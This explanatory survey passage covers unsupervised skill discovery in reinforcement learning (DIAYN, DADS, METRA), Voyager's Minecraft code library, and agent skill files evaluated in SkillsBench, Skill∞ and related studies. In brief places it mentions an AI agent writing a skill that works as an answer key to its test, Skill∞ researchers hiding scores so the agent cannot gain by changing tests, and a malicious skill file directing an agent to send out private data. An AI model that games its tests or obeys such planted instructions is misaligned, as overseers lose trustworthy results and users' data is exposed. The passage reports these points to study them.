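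DADS learned several gaits for the half cheetah, ways for the ant to cross the floor, and stable walking for a humanoid. It tended to avoid flips because landings are hard to predict. When the ant had to walk to a given point, the DADS planner got it closer than a standard method that learned a world model of single actions, even when that method had been trained on the same goal. With a reward only for arriving, the planner still worked for goals up to about 20 metres away.

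Sharma and colleagues also trained the same kind of controller on top of DIAYN's skills and on top of those from their own method, DADS. The controller reached the goals with DADS's skills but not with DIAYN's, probably because a DIAYN skill can take quite different paths on different runs, so errors accumulate when a controller runs several in a row. DIAYN's skills can sometimes be combined, since they did well on waypoints in DIAYN's own paper. But the result suggests that a varied set of skills makes a poor library if the controller can't rely on what each skill will do.

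The method also works outside simulation. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained a small four-legged robot for about 20 hours without a task reward. It learned to stay upright within the first hour, had a regular gait after five or six hours, and could reliably walk in different directions after about 16. When the researchers ran skills at random, the robot covered about 2.2 metres in ten seconds and fell in 5% of trials. A planner could then use the skills to guide the robot to a marked box.

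People still shaped the result. They set the method to vary the robot's position on the floor, helped reset the robot after falls, and ended an episode whenever the robot tilted by more than about 25 degrees. They didn't directly reward the robot for staying upright, but doing so gave it more steps in which to collect reward.

### Distance instead of recognizability

Mutual information has a weakness that better training can't remove. If four skills hold the robot's arm at four slightly different angles, a good discriminator can tell them apart with certainty. Each skill then gets the maximum reward of log 4 per step, so the robot would get no extra reward for driving across the building.

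Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replace mutual information with a measure that depends on how far apart the skills' states are (the *Wasserstein dependency measure*). They define distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The system learns a map φ that turns each state into a point in a small space, often with only two dimensions, under the constraint that states one step apart lie at most 1 apart on the map. Each skill is a direction z on this map, and the reward for a step is the distance moved in that direction:

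reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

When the rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, so the total is (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z. Suppose the robot can reach any arm position within 5 steps, while the far end of the corridor is 40 steps away. A skill that only moves the arm can get a total reward of at most 5, while one that drives down the corridor can get up to 40. Because the map has limited space, training uses it for the changes that take the most steps to make.

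Of the methods compared in five simulated environments, only METRA learned varied ways of moving for a four-legged body and a humanoid from camera images alone. The comparison included 11 earlier methods, though not all of them were run in every environment. On five later tasks, a controller trained on task rewards performed best or close to best when it used METRA's skills. The skills could also reach a chosen state without further training, because the map shows which direction to take. All the tests involved moving a body or handling objects, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of skill.

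A later comparison gives a sense of how much the change of measure matters. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) scored methods by the number of floor squares the ant's skills visited, minus the squares in a forbidden area. When the forbidden area was a hole in the floor, METRA scored 1,179 and DIAYN about 4.

Methods that maximize distance can still miss useful skills. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that earlier methods, given a robot arm and an object, learned to move the gripper around and ignored the object. One of those methods maximized ordinary geometric distance, which was easiest to do by moving the gripper. Their alternative counts a change as larger when the current skills rarely produce it. Once arm movements become routine, they bring less reward, and pushing the object becomes a better way to gain it.

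### The geometry of a skill set

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) treats each policy as a point in space and determines how useful skills learned by maximizing mutual information can be when the later task is unknown.

Suppose the robot's world has only three states, and under one policy it spends 70% of its time in the kitchen, 20% in the storeroom and 10% in the lamp room. That policy is the point (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), where discounting gives later steps less weight in the shares. The shares add up to 1, so every policy lies in a triangle. Some points in the triangle are impossible because the robot needs time to move between rooms. The possible points form a flat-sided shape with corners, since a robot that picks between two policies at random can achieve any point on the line between them.

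A reward gives each room a value. A policy's average reward is the sum of those values, each multiplied by the share of time the policy spends in that room. Because the possible shares form a flat-sided shape, this sum is always highest at a corner, though other points may tie. So for every reward that depends only on the state, the policy at some corner is a best policy, and every corner is best for some such reward. A library with a policy for each corner would contain a best policy for any such task.

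Maximizing mutual information doesn't produce that library, because it usually finds far too few skills. Mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's shares and the average shares of the whole set, so maximizing it favours the corners farthest from that average. Each skill it finds is the best policy for some reward, but except in special cases where many corners are equally far from the average, the number of different skills can't exceed the number of states. A world with 10 states and 4 actions can have as many as 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, but this method would find at most 10 skills. Simply running the best of these skills will therefore fall short on many tasks, and asking for more skills would only add copies.

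The paper's main theorem is more favourable, but it concerns the average of the skills. When the skills are at the farthest corners, the greatest divergence between their average and any policy is as small as possible. In the theorem, an opponent chooses the reward after seeing where the system starts. The system is penalized for any reward it misses compared with the best policy, and also for how far it moves from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The opponent can make rewards so large that missing any of them is worse than moving, which forces the system all the way to a corner. The best starting point is therefore the one that minimizes the distance to the farthest corner, and that is the average of the skills.

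The theorem assumes an idealized kind of learning in which the system can change the shares of time directly and exactly, without gathering data or working out which neural network weights to adjust. Its guarantee is also for the worst possible reward, whereas a person who asks for water isn't choosing the task to be difficult.

### Why later methods added guidance

The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, but only a small fraction of them are useful. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid whose policy sets 69 numbers at each step. Neither method found skills resembling ordinary human motion. Under METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. These movements were diverse but seem unlikely to be useful for any task.

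The method starts with 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid moves, an encoder learns to map every moment of a recording to the same direction in the skill space, and different recordings to different directions. The system then trains with DIAYN's reward. When it draws a recording's direction, the reward teaches the policy to imitate that recording, and when it draws a direction in between, the policy learns something new but related. The recordings contained only one sidestep, to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. A controller could then send it to random places in a 20-by-20-metre area in a requested style. When asked to go backwards to a goal in front of it, the humanoid took a long detour rather than turn around and run. The skills are still variations on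 single motions, and blends such as punching while walking remain future work.

Researchers have also taken guidance from videos or language models, as Rho and colleagues did earlier in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024). Rho and colleagues consider such guidance too general for a body with many joints, because a description of a movement leaves most of the joint angles unspecified.

Guidance can also keep a system away from harm. In one of Luan and colleagues' tests, the ant was supposed to explore only the northern part of the floor. METRA, which spreads out in all directions, scored about −1,426. COLLIE adjusts a reward like METRA's based on how close each state is to states already labelled good or bad. With labels on just 40 short stretches of behaviour, it scored 1,333. A program assigned the labels using fixed rules, but COLLIE still did well when the researchers made some labels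 near the boundary wrong.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, found that a METRA skill could change its meaning during training, so that old recordings of "skill 3" no longer matched what skill 3 did. A skill trained from one starting position also took different paths from other positions, which is a serious fault in a library meant for reuse. To address this, they relabelled old recordings to match the current skills and hid unneeded information about the wider surroundings from the policy. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, avoided open-ended exploration by cutting unlabelled recordings of behaviour into skills and grouping those into larger ones. In an early demonstration, the resulting hierarchy sped up learning on later tasks.

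### Whether diversity is an objective

Searching for variety instead of a particular result is an older idea. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described *novelty search*, a form of simulated evolution. Such methods normally keep the candidates that come closest to a goal and make altered copies of them, but novelty search keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier ones. In a maze where the direct route towards the exit leads to a dead end, a search that rewards closeness to the exit may get stuck. Novelty search can help there because it keeps candidates that reach new places, even if they move away from the exit.

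Novelty search doesn't measure progress toward the exit, but it still ranks candidates by a number, so it has a training objective. DIAYN, DADS and METRA have training objectives too. These objectives are unusual because they don't specify an outcome. If skill 1 takes the agent to the kitchen and skill 2 takes it to the storeroom, swapping the two leaves DIAYN's total reward unchanged, so knowing the training objective isn't enough to predict what skill 1 will do.

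Such an objective can still favour some outcomes over others. DADS discouraged flips, METRA favours changes that take many steps, and the real robot learned to stay on its feet. Human choices about what to measure also matter. In novelty search, someone must decide how to compare two behaviours. Eysenbach and colleagues count it as an advantage that DIAYN needs no such hand-made distance, yet their ant did better when they chose the discriminator's inputs.

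Learning skills without a task reward doesn't give the trained robot a standing objective. After training, the engineers can switch off the discriminator, and the policy will still run skill 3 when it receives the number 3, but something has to supply that number. During training a program draws it at random, which doesn't help with a real task. For a real task, DIAYN's controller uses the task's reward to learn which skills to choose, DADS's planner compares predicted rewards, and METRA needs either a trained controller or a target state that gives it a direction. The skills therefore need a supplied goal once they are used for a task. A person could also choose the skills directly, using the library as a toolbox. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that game players might control complex robots this way.

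Separating skill learning from skill use is a design choice. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns its options while it plays. The choices it makes to pursue the task determine the experience it learns from, and each new option changes what it can choose next. Its options therefore depend on the task from the beginning, even when no reward specifies what each option should do.

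## Voyager: a Minecraft agent that writes its own skills

Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft and builds a skill library as it goes. Its skills are short programs written by a language model rather than trained policies. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*VOYAGER*, 2023) built it on GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. Because the skills weren't trained with a reward, Voyager is a good case for studying whether combining skills can produce broad competence.

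Minecraft has no set ending. Players collect materials from a landscape made of blocks and craft them into tools, and each grade of tool lets them mine the material for the next. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond.

### One cycle

Voyager starts each cycle by prompting GPT-4 for a task. The prompt contains fixed instructions, the player's inventory and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 returns one short task, such as crafting a stone shovel. Wang and colleagues call this component the *automatic curriculum*.

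Voyager then searches its library. An older model, GPT-3.5, writes general advice about the task. Voyager converts this advice and the latest messages from the game into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library holds an embedding of each skill's description, and Voyager retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match best. In a check of 309 searches, these five included the right skill 96.5% of the time.

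Next, GPT-4 writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five skills, the player's situation and some ready-made functions for controlling the game. Voyager runs the program and collects any error messages and progress reports. In the paper's shovel example, the feedback showed that the player needed two more sticks, and two more planks to make them. GPT-4 rewrote the program to check for both and make whatever was missing. In another example, the program tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe after seeing the error.

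After each run, a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. This verifier receives the task and the player's new situation, but not the program. If the task was to mine three logs and the player has two oak logs and two spruce logs, the verifier should accept the result. If the task failed, the verifier suggests what to do differently, and GPT-4 tries again, up to four rounds in total.

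When a program succeeds, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it and Voyager stores the program under that description. If all four rounds fail, Voyager adds the task to its list of failed tasks and gets a new one from the curriculum.

Voyager splits the controller's job between two components. The curriculum picks the task, and the code-writing call selects which skills to use and in what order.

### How one skill calls another

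One of the skills printed in the paper catches five fish. It first checks whether the player has a fishing rod. If not, it calls an earlier skill, `craftFishingRod`, before it looks for water and starts fishing. This follows the instructions to GPT-4 in the code-writing prompt, which are to assume little about what the player is carrying and to collect missing items by reusing existing programs. In the language of options, calling the earlier skill enlarges the initiation set, because the fishing skill can start without a rod.

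Another printed skill, for making wooden planks, has a fault in this kind of step. It looks for a log in the player's inventory and records its kind. If there is no log, it calls a skill that mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so the record stays empty and the program tries to craft planks of an undefined kind. The skill works whenever the player already has a log, and one successful run from such a start is enough for Voyager to store it. The fault would appear only when a later skill called it with no logs in the inventory.

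Nested calls may also be less common than these examples suggest. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) counted the calls between stored skills when a weaker, openly available model wrote Voyager's code. Over six runs, hardly any stored skill was called by another. With a model like that, the library may help mostly by providing examples to adapt.

Voyager combined two older ideas. In *Code as Policies* (2022), a language model turns commands in everyday language into robot programs by recombining existing functions, and it writes any missing functions itself. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that builds a library of functions as it solves programming problems, with later functions calling earlier ones. After six rounds of learning, the system could sort a list with just five calls to library functions.

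### Results in 2023

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing methods for language-model agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into subgoals. They ran each method three times, with 160 prompting iterations (rounds of asking the model for code) per run.

Voyager found an average of about 63 distinct items per run (63, 58 and 67), 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the other methods. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five. The next table gives the average number of iterations each method took to make its first tool of each grade. ReAct and Reflexion made no tools.

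| Method | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

In a second test, the agents started in a new world with no items and attempted four tasks that Voyager had not seen. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 iterations per attempt. The table shows the average number of iterations for successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets.

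| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | (0) | (0) | (0) | (0) | 0 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | (0) | 30 (2) | 4 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) | 11 of 12 |
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) | 12 of 12 |

Three runs are enough to distinguish 6 iterations from 92, but they give little evidence about the difference between one diamond tool and none. When Shi and colleagues reran Voyager's code with GPT-5-mini, a newer model, Voyager made a diamond tool in two of six runs.

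Voyager also had a lot of help with the basics of the game. It controls the player through Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft, and never sees the screen. One function, `mineBlock`, finds blocks of a given kind up to 32 blocks away, walks to them and mines them. The player also keeps its items when it dies. Wang and colleagues chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, because those agents also have to handle seeing and aiming.

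This kind of help still makes a large difference to much stronger models. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong et al., 2026) tested current agents on eight stages of Minecraft's survival game, with one run per stage and setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3 out of 100 when it used screenshots, keyboard and mouse, and 51.2 when it received the game's state as text and could call functions for simple actions such as mining a block. When the game also paused while the model was thinking, the scores were 38.4 and 81.0, respectively. No model completed any stage from the screen. Voyager's results are thus about combining actions that already work, which is easier than playing Minecraft as people do.

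### Which part produced the breadth

An overall objective was not enough to produce breadth. Wang and colleagues told all three comparison methods to "explore the world and get as many items as possible", which is close to Voyager's own goal. ReAct found two to four items per run over 160 iterations.

The researchers removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time. Replacing the curriculum reduced performance the most. When a program picked the next task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, the agent found 93% fewer items. The tasks were possible, but the random order made them too hard. For example, an agent can't make a clock until it has found gold and redstone and has the tools to mine them.

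Removing the verifier cut the number of items Voyager found by 73%. Without it, the agent has no good way to tell whether to move on or try again. Voyager also found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

Removing the library hurt performance less. Without it, Voyager kept up with the full system at first but levelled off later in the run. As the first table shows, it reached wooden and stone tools about as quickly and took somewhat longer to reach iron. On the unseen tasks it failed only one of 12 attempts, though the full system needed 22% to 47% fewer iterations.

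The comparison with AutoGPT also suggests that checking outcomes mattered more than having stored skills. On the unseen tasks, GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both AutoGPT and Voyager, and both received error messages and reports from the game. The main remaining difference between AutoGPT and Voyager without its library was the verifier. AutoGPT counted a subgoal as done if the program ran without an error, so a program that collected wood and sticks but never made the pickaxe could pass. AutoGPT succeeded in none of its 12 attempts, against 11 for Voyager without the library. Giving AutoGPT the library raised its total only to four. The two systems' prompts also differed, so the verifier may not account for the whole gap.

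GPT-4 had also learned a great deal about Minecraft before Voyager's first cycle. Wang and colleagues found they didn't need a Minecraft encyclopedia, because even GPT-3.5 had already learned enough about the game. The curriculum could put wood before stone and stone before iron because GPT-4 was trained on text about Minecraft. In an unfamiliar world, the model would have to discover the order.

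These results give the composition thesis only modest support. Stored skills made Voyager faster and helped it keep finding new things late in a run, but most of its breadth depended on the controller choosing a feasible next task and checking whether the agent had completed it.

### An instruction to seek variety

The curriculum's prompt gives the agent an "ultimate goal" of discovering "as many diverse things as possible", completing a similarly wide range of tasks, and becoming the world's best Minecraft player. The prompt includes this goal every time the curriculum picks a task, which gives GPT-4 a reason to prefer one task over another. Voyager as a whole therefore has a standing objective, which its designers wrote.

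The objective appears only in the curriculum. The code-writing call gets a single task, the verifier checks the outcome of that task, and the fishing program contains nothing about discovery. The researchers removed the objective for the test on unseen tasks. They supplied each task, GPT-4 split it into subgoals, and the library worked as before. In another demonstration, people took over the curriculum's role and guided Voyager step by step through building a house. The relocation reply fits Voyager in that its objective is in the controller, but the designers could replace that objective without rewriting any skills.

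A goal of variety may not unify behaviour in the way that a goal of reaching one particular outcome would. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Voyager's automatic curriculum with a fixed list of ten tasks, starting with three wood logs and ending with a diamond. Each task is on the list because it leads to the diamond, so fishing would waste time, and the agent has nothing left to do once it has the diamond. When the goal is variety, a first fish is as good as a first piece of iron, a second fish is worth much less, and the agent never finishes. Wang and colleagues liken their curriculum to novelty search for this reason.

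A goal of variety can still settle conflicts between tasks. The prompt favours new tasks over old ones and allows repeats, such as mining iron again, only when the agent needs more materials for something harder. Thirty items appear in the lists from all three runs, including an iron pickaxe, a shield and a full set of iron armour. Beyond those, the runs differed. One found cactus and pufferfish, another amethyst and a spyglass, and the third a clock and a diamond sword. Someone who knew only the instruction could have predicted the tools fairly well, but not what else each run would find.

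The shared items don't prove that GPT-4 worked out for itself that armour helps with exploring, because the game makes players get tools in a certain order, the prompt asks for better equipment, and GPT-4's training data describes how people usually play. But seeking variety doesn't remove Bostrom's worry, since an agent that tries to discover as much as it can, with no limit on time or scope, also benefits from gathering resources and protecting itself. A separate test would be needed to tell whether Voyager's components choose actions for their consequences.

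The designers' choice of what to check also limited the diversity of Voyager's tasks, which differ mainly in the items collected. The verifier checks success mostly from the player's belongings, so the curriculum prompt excludes building, placing, planting and trading, whose results would be hard to confirm. It also excludes digging a shelter, even at night, so that the agent keeps exploring.

### What later agents kept and dropped

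Some later Minecraft agents kept the code library but no longer had the language model write it. Odyssey (2025) uses 183 skills that its developers wrote by hand, some of them carried over from Voyager, and the model only has to pick suitable ones. In tests by Shi and colleagues, it reached every tier of tools on the first attempt. ADAM (2025) starts with 47 handwritten skills and runs experiments to learn what each one requires and produces. It made a diamond tool in all three of its runs with GPT-5-mini but did not get past stone tools with the weaker model. These agents are reliable at tasks their developers foresaw, which gives them only limited breadth.

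Shi and colleagues' own system still writes its skills, but it manages them more actively. It stores each skill with its requirements and effects. To plan, it works backwards from the goal, looking for a skill that would achieve it, then for skills that would meet that skill's requirements, and so on. It asks the language model for a plan only when no stored skill helps. When a task fails, the system traces the failure through the skills that ran and repairs the faulty ones. It also merges duplicate skills.

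With GPT-5-mini, this system made a diamond tool in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average, while Voyager's two successes took 99. A version without the repair step failed to make one in any of three runs. The full system used about 3.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. Shi and colleagues also retested earlier tasks during learning and found that Voyager's success on them fell quickly, even though it never deletes a skill. Keeping a program in the library evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep using it well.

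Other agents don't need a game to have a programming interface like Mineflayer. *VistaWise* (2025) keeps a library of functions that the model can search, but these functions press keys and move the mouse. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also drops the stored programs. A planner picks one small task at a time, and a single trained policy reads the screen and carries out the task with keyboard and mouse. A separate model estimates when the task is complete. The system then checks the result and moves on, retries or makes a new plan.

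This agent can craft an iron pickaxe from scratch. With the same trained policy, the full system reached its goals more than twice as often as a version that moved on after a fixed time. So even with the skills in a neural network, deciding when a skill has finished still makes a large difference, as it did in Voyager.

Agents that learn Minecraft mainly through training need other kinds of guidance. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), Dreamer V3 needed hand-designed rewards. Pan-4B learned from 500,000 hours of internet video and then from 2,000 hours of expert play with labelled actions.

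Researchers have also applied Voyager's design to robots, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. Many of these systems keep the cycle of writing, running, repairing and storing skills, but make it harder for a skill to enter the library. Voyager stores a program after a language model judges that it has succeeded once. RoboBridge replaces a stored skill only if the new version does better in simulated trials that were not used to develop it. Without that check, its success rate fell from 83% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. Another system, RATs, also keeps the idea of a curriculum by having its agents propose their own practice tasks.

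Robot experiments also show that a larger library isn't always better. A system called ASPIRE learned skills from up to 90 tasks and then attempted ten longer ones that it had not practised. Its average success rose from about 5% with an empty library to about 30% with the full one. But on a task that involved turning on a stove and placing a coffee pot, success under altered conditions was 68% with skills from 50 tasks and 26% with skills from all 90. Neither ASPIRE nor Voyager has a step for removing outdated or misleading skills. Li and colleagues found no robot study that changed a camera, a robot or its control functions in a controlled way and then measured how much of a stored code library still worked.

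## Skill files for language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Voyager's skills are programs that call Minecraft functions, so they are useless outside the game. Agents that work on ordinary computers often use a looser kind of skill, a folder of written instructions that a language model reads when a task requires it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the usual format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) and made it an open standard that December. Other companies' agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, now load the same folders.

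Public collections of these folders grew quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and about 2 million a few months later, although the second figure includes duplicates of skills that appear in more than one kind of source. Most skills are small. About 60% of those the researchers could download consist of a single file, and the median set of instructions is about 1,200 tokens.

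### What the file contains and what the model decides

Every skill folder has a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. When an agent starts up, its software puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the prompt. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the model opens the whole file. SKILL.md can also point to other files in the folder, which the model opens only if it needs them. Anthropic calls this *progressive disclosure*. It lets a folder hold far more text than the model could read at once.

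Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDFs. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble editing them, for instance to fill in a form.

| Part of the PDF skill | What it holds | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | A summary of what the skill is for | Whether this task calls for the skill |
| SKILL.md | General instructions for PDFs | How they apply to this document |
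| forms.md | Instructions for filling in forms | Whether to open the file, and what to write in each field |
| A Python script | A program that lists the fields in a form | Whether to run it, and what to do with the list |

The script gives the same result every time, and the model can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its prompt. Everything else depends on the model's judgement. The skill's description serves as an option's initiation set, but only as advice, so the model can still open the PDF skill for a spreadsheet or ignore it when given a form. A skill doesn't have to specify a termination condition either, so the model must work out from the instructions or the document when the form is finished.

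Unlike an option, a skill file can contain a goal, because its instructions are in English and can include any aim its author chooses. A library of skill files is therefore free of goals only if its authors have kept them out. Anthropic warns, for example, that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send private data elsewhere, and recommends reading a skill from an unfamiliar source before installing it.

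### Human-written skills in SkillsBench

To measure whether skills help, Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks from professional work, such as analysing investment funds' filings or scheduling a factory around maintenance. Each task comes with a program that checks the result. The skills came from public repositories or the contributors' earlier experience, and the task instructions never mention them. The researchers tested 18 pairings of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each pairing had three attempts at every task with skills and three without.

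Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in software engineering and mathematics, at 11.6 and 9.7. Li and colleagues think that models have already learned much of what they need for programming, while specialist procedures are rarer in their training data. In one task, the agent had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the distribution US government hydrologists use and the exact function calls, they passed 68.5% of the time.

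Skills can partly make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them (32.7%).

Skills, however, lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or led the model away from a better approach of its own. Others required a tool that the model couldn't debug.

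The average gain probably overstates what a typical user would see. Reviewers rejected proposed tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter of a quality ranking. Those skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also object that SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks too closely. Their example is a task to count flood days at a set of stations. Its three skills explain how to download water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days. Together they come close to a complete solution. SkillsBench's reviewers checked skills for answers to particular tasks, and each of these three could be useful elsewhere. But whoever put the three together had already done much of the composition, leaving the agent to carry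 it out.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate their own skills. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this with three of their combinations. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

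| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In all three cases, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with none. To find out why, the researchers read a small number of runs, chosen mainly for the large difference between results with and without self-written skills. Often the second session never found the skills. In 10 of the 12 runs they read with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't open or mention them. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared one attempt, and writing the skills could use it up. On a task to convert a 3D model, the first session produced a correct file while studying the problem, but saved it only in a temporary folder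 because it had been told not to solve the task. The attempt ended before the second session produced anything.

When agents did use skills they had written themselves, the harm came from mistakes stated with confidence. In one skill, an agent wrote that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. In the next session, the agent ran the script without checking it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill had warned against this assumption. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, so the human author's advantage may have been knowing what the test expected.

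In the case where self-written skills did best, the skill written in the first session listed the exact components the test would check, so it was effectively an answer key and useless for any other task. The figures therefore reflect several problems, only some of which concern how well models write skills. They do show that letting an agent write its own instructions, with no check on whether they work, isn't a dependable way to build a library.

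### Improving skills by their measured success

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) added that check. In this system, one agent starts from a nearly empty skill, watches a second agent attempt practice tasks with it, and reads the record to find out what went wrong. The first agent then writes one or two revised versions, has them tested, and sends each to a separate reviewer that never sees its reasoning. The reviewer rejects any version that makes no real change or that the second agent never opened, since any improvement from such a version could only be luck. The process ends when the first agent sees little left to fix or has written four revisions.

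On 83 SkillsBench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model throughout, the pass rates were:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before each task | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its improved procedure | 60.7% |

The system is named after its "improved procedure." The instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, which Tao and colleagues call the *meta-skill*, so the agent can apply them to themselves. Before the main test, the agent revised the meta-skill using skills from several fields. The most useful change was a stricter standard of evidence. Under the revised meta-skill, a fault counts as fixed only when a new run shows progress on it. Previously, the new instructions only had to mention the fault.

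Measured success drives the process at both levels. A task skill's score is its average reward from the tests, over all practice tasks and attempts. A meta-skill's score is the average amount by which it raises the scores of other skills:

gain from a meta-skill = average of (score of the improved skill − score of the starting skill)

If an agent passes one attempt in five with a starting skill and three in five after revision, the meta-skill's gain on that skill is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The improving agent doesn't have to keep the highest-scoring version. It can build on a version with an unchanged score if it finds evidence in the record of progress on the right problem. But it makes that choice to pass more tests later, and the researchers gave it no access to the scoring so that it couldn't gain by changing the tests.

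The tests therefore supply a training objective, although the process changes the skill's text, not the model's weights. The finished skill need not mention the score, and an agent that uses it to edit a video has only the user's request as its goal. The agent that improves the skill also works on a supplied goal, since someone gives it a skill to improve and a limit on revisions. It would have a standing objective if it were left to decide indefinitely which skills to improve next. The system does show that a library's quality can come from an objective even when no goals are written in the library.

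Skill∞'s advantage over human-written skills varies by field. In mathematics, Tao and colleagues report 92% for Skill∞ and 40% for human-written skills, but this covers only five tasks, which alone add about 3 points to the overall average. Human-written skills remained better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science and finance. Repeated testing may be a poor substitute for knowing the rules of a specialist field. The comparison also favours Skill∞ in one respect, because it developed a separate skill for each of the 83 tasks, with practice and feedback, whereas the human authors drew on work they had done for other purposes. Because any positive reward counts as a pass here, these percentages aren't directly comparable with SkillsBench's own averages.

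### Finding the right skill among 34,000

In both of these studies, the agent had the relevant skills already installed. Users rarely prepare a task that carefully. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and gave agents 84 SkillsBench tasks under progressively harder conditions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
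| The task's own skills, loaded only if the agent chose to | 51.2% |
| The task's own skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The agent scored 20 points higher with the right skills loaded than with no skills. When it had to search for them, it kept less than a quarter of that gain. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than with no skills when the collection didn't include the skills made for the task.

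Part of the loss came from the search. The best method, which let the agent reword its query and inspect the results, placed 65.5% of the right skills among the top five, compared with 47.0% for a single search using the task description. But much of the loss came before any search was needed, when the agent had already been given the skills. Claude opened all of the task's own skills in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were included.

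This seems to conflict with SkillsBench, where Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills usually wasn't the main difficulty. However, they counted a run as using skills if the agent opened at least one, and there were no irrelevant skills to distract it. An agent that opens the file on downloading water levels but misses the one on flood thresholds would count as having used skills, but would probably fail the task.

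Loading more skills isn't enough either. Kimi opened skills in 86% of runs and Claude in 62%, but forcing Kimi to load all of them made almost no difference to its pass rate. Adapting the skills helped more. When Liu and colleagues let the agent explore the task and rewrite the skills it had retrieved, it recovered much of the lost performance, provided the search had found something relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark with no skills of its own, searching and rewriting together raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

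### Whether agents follow what they retrieve

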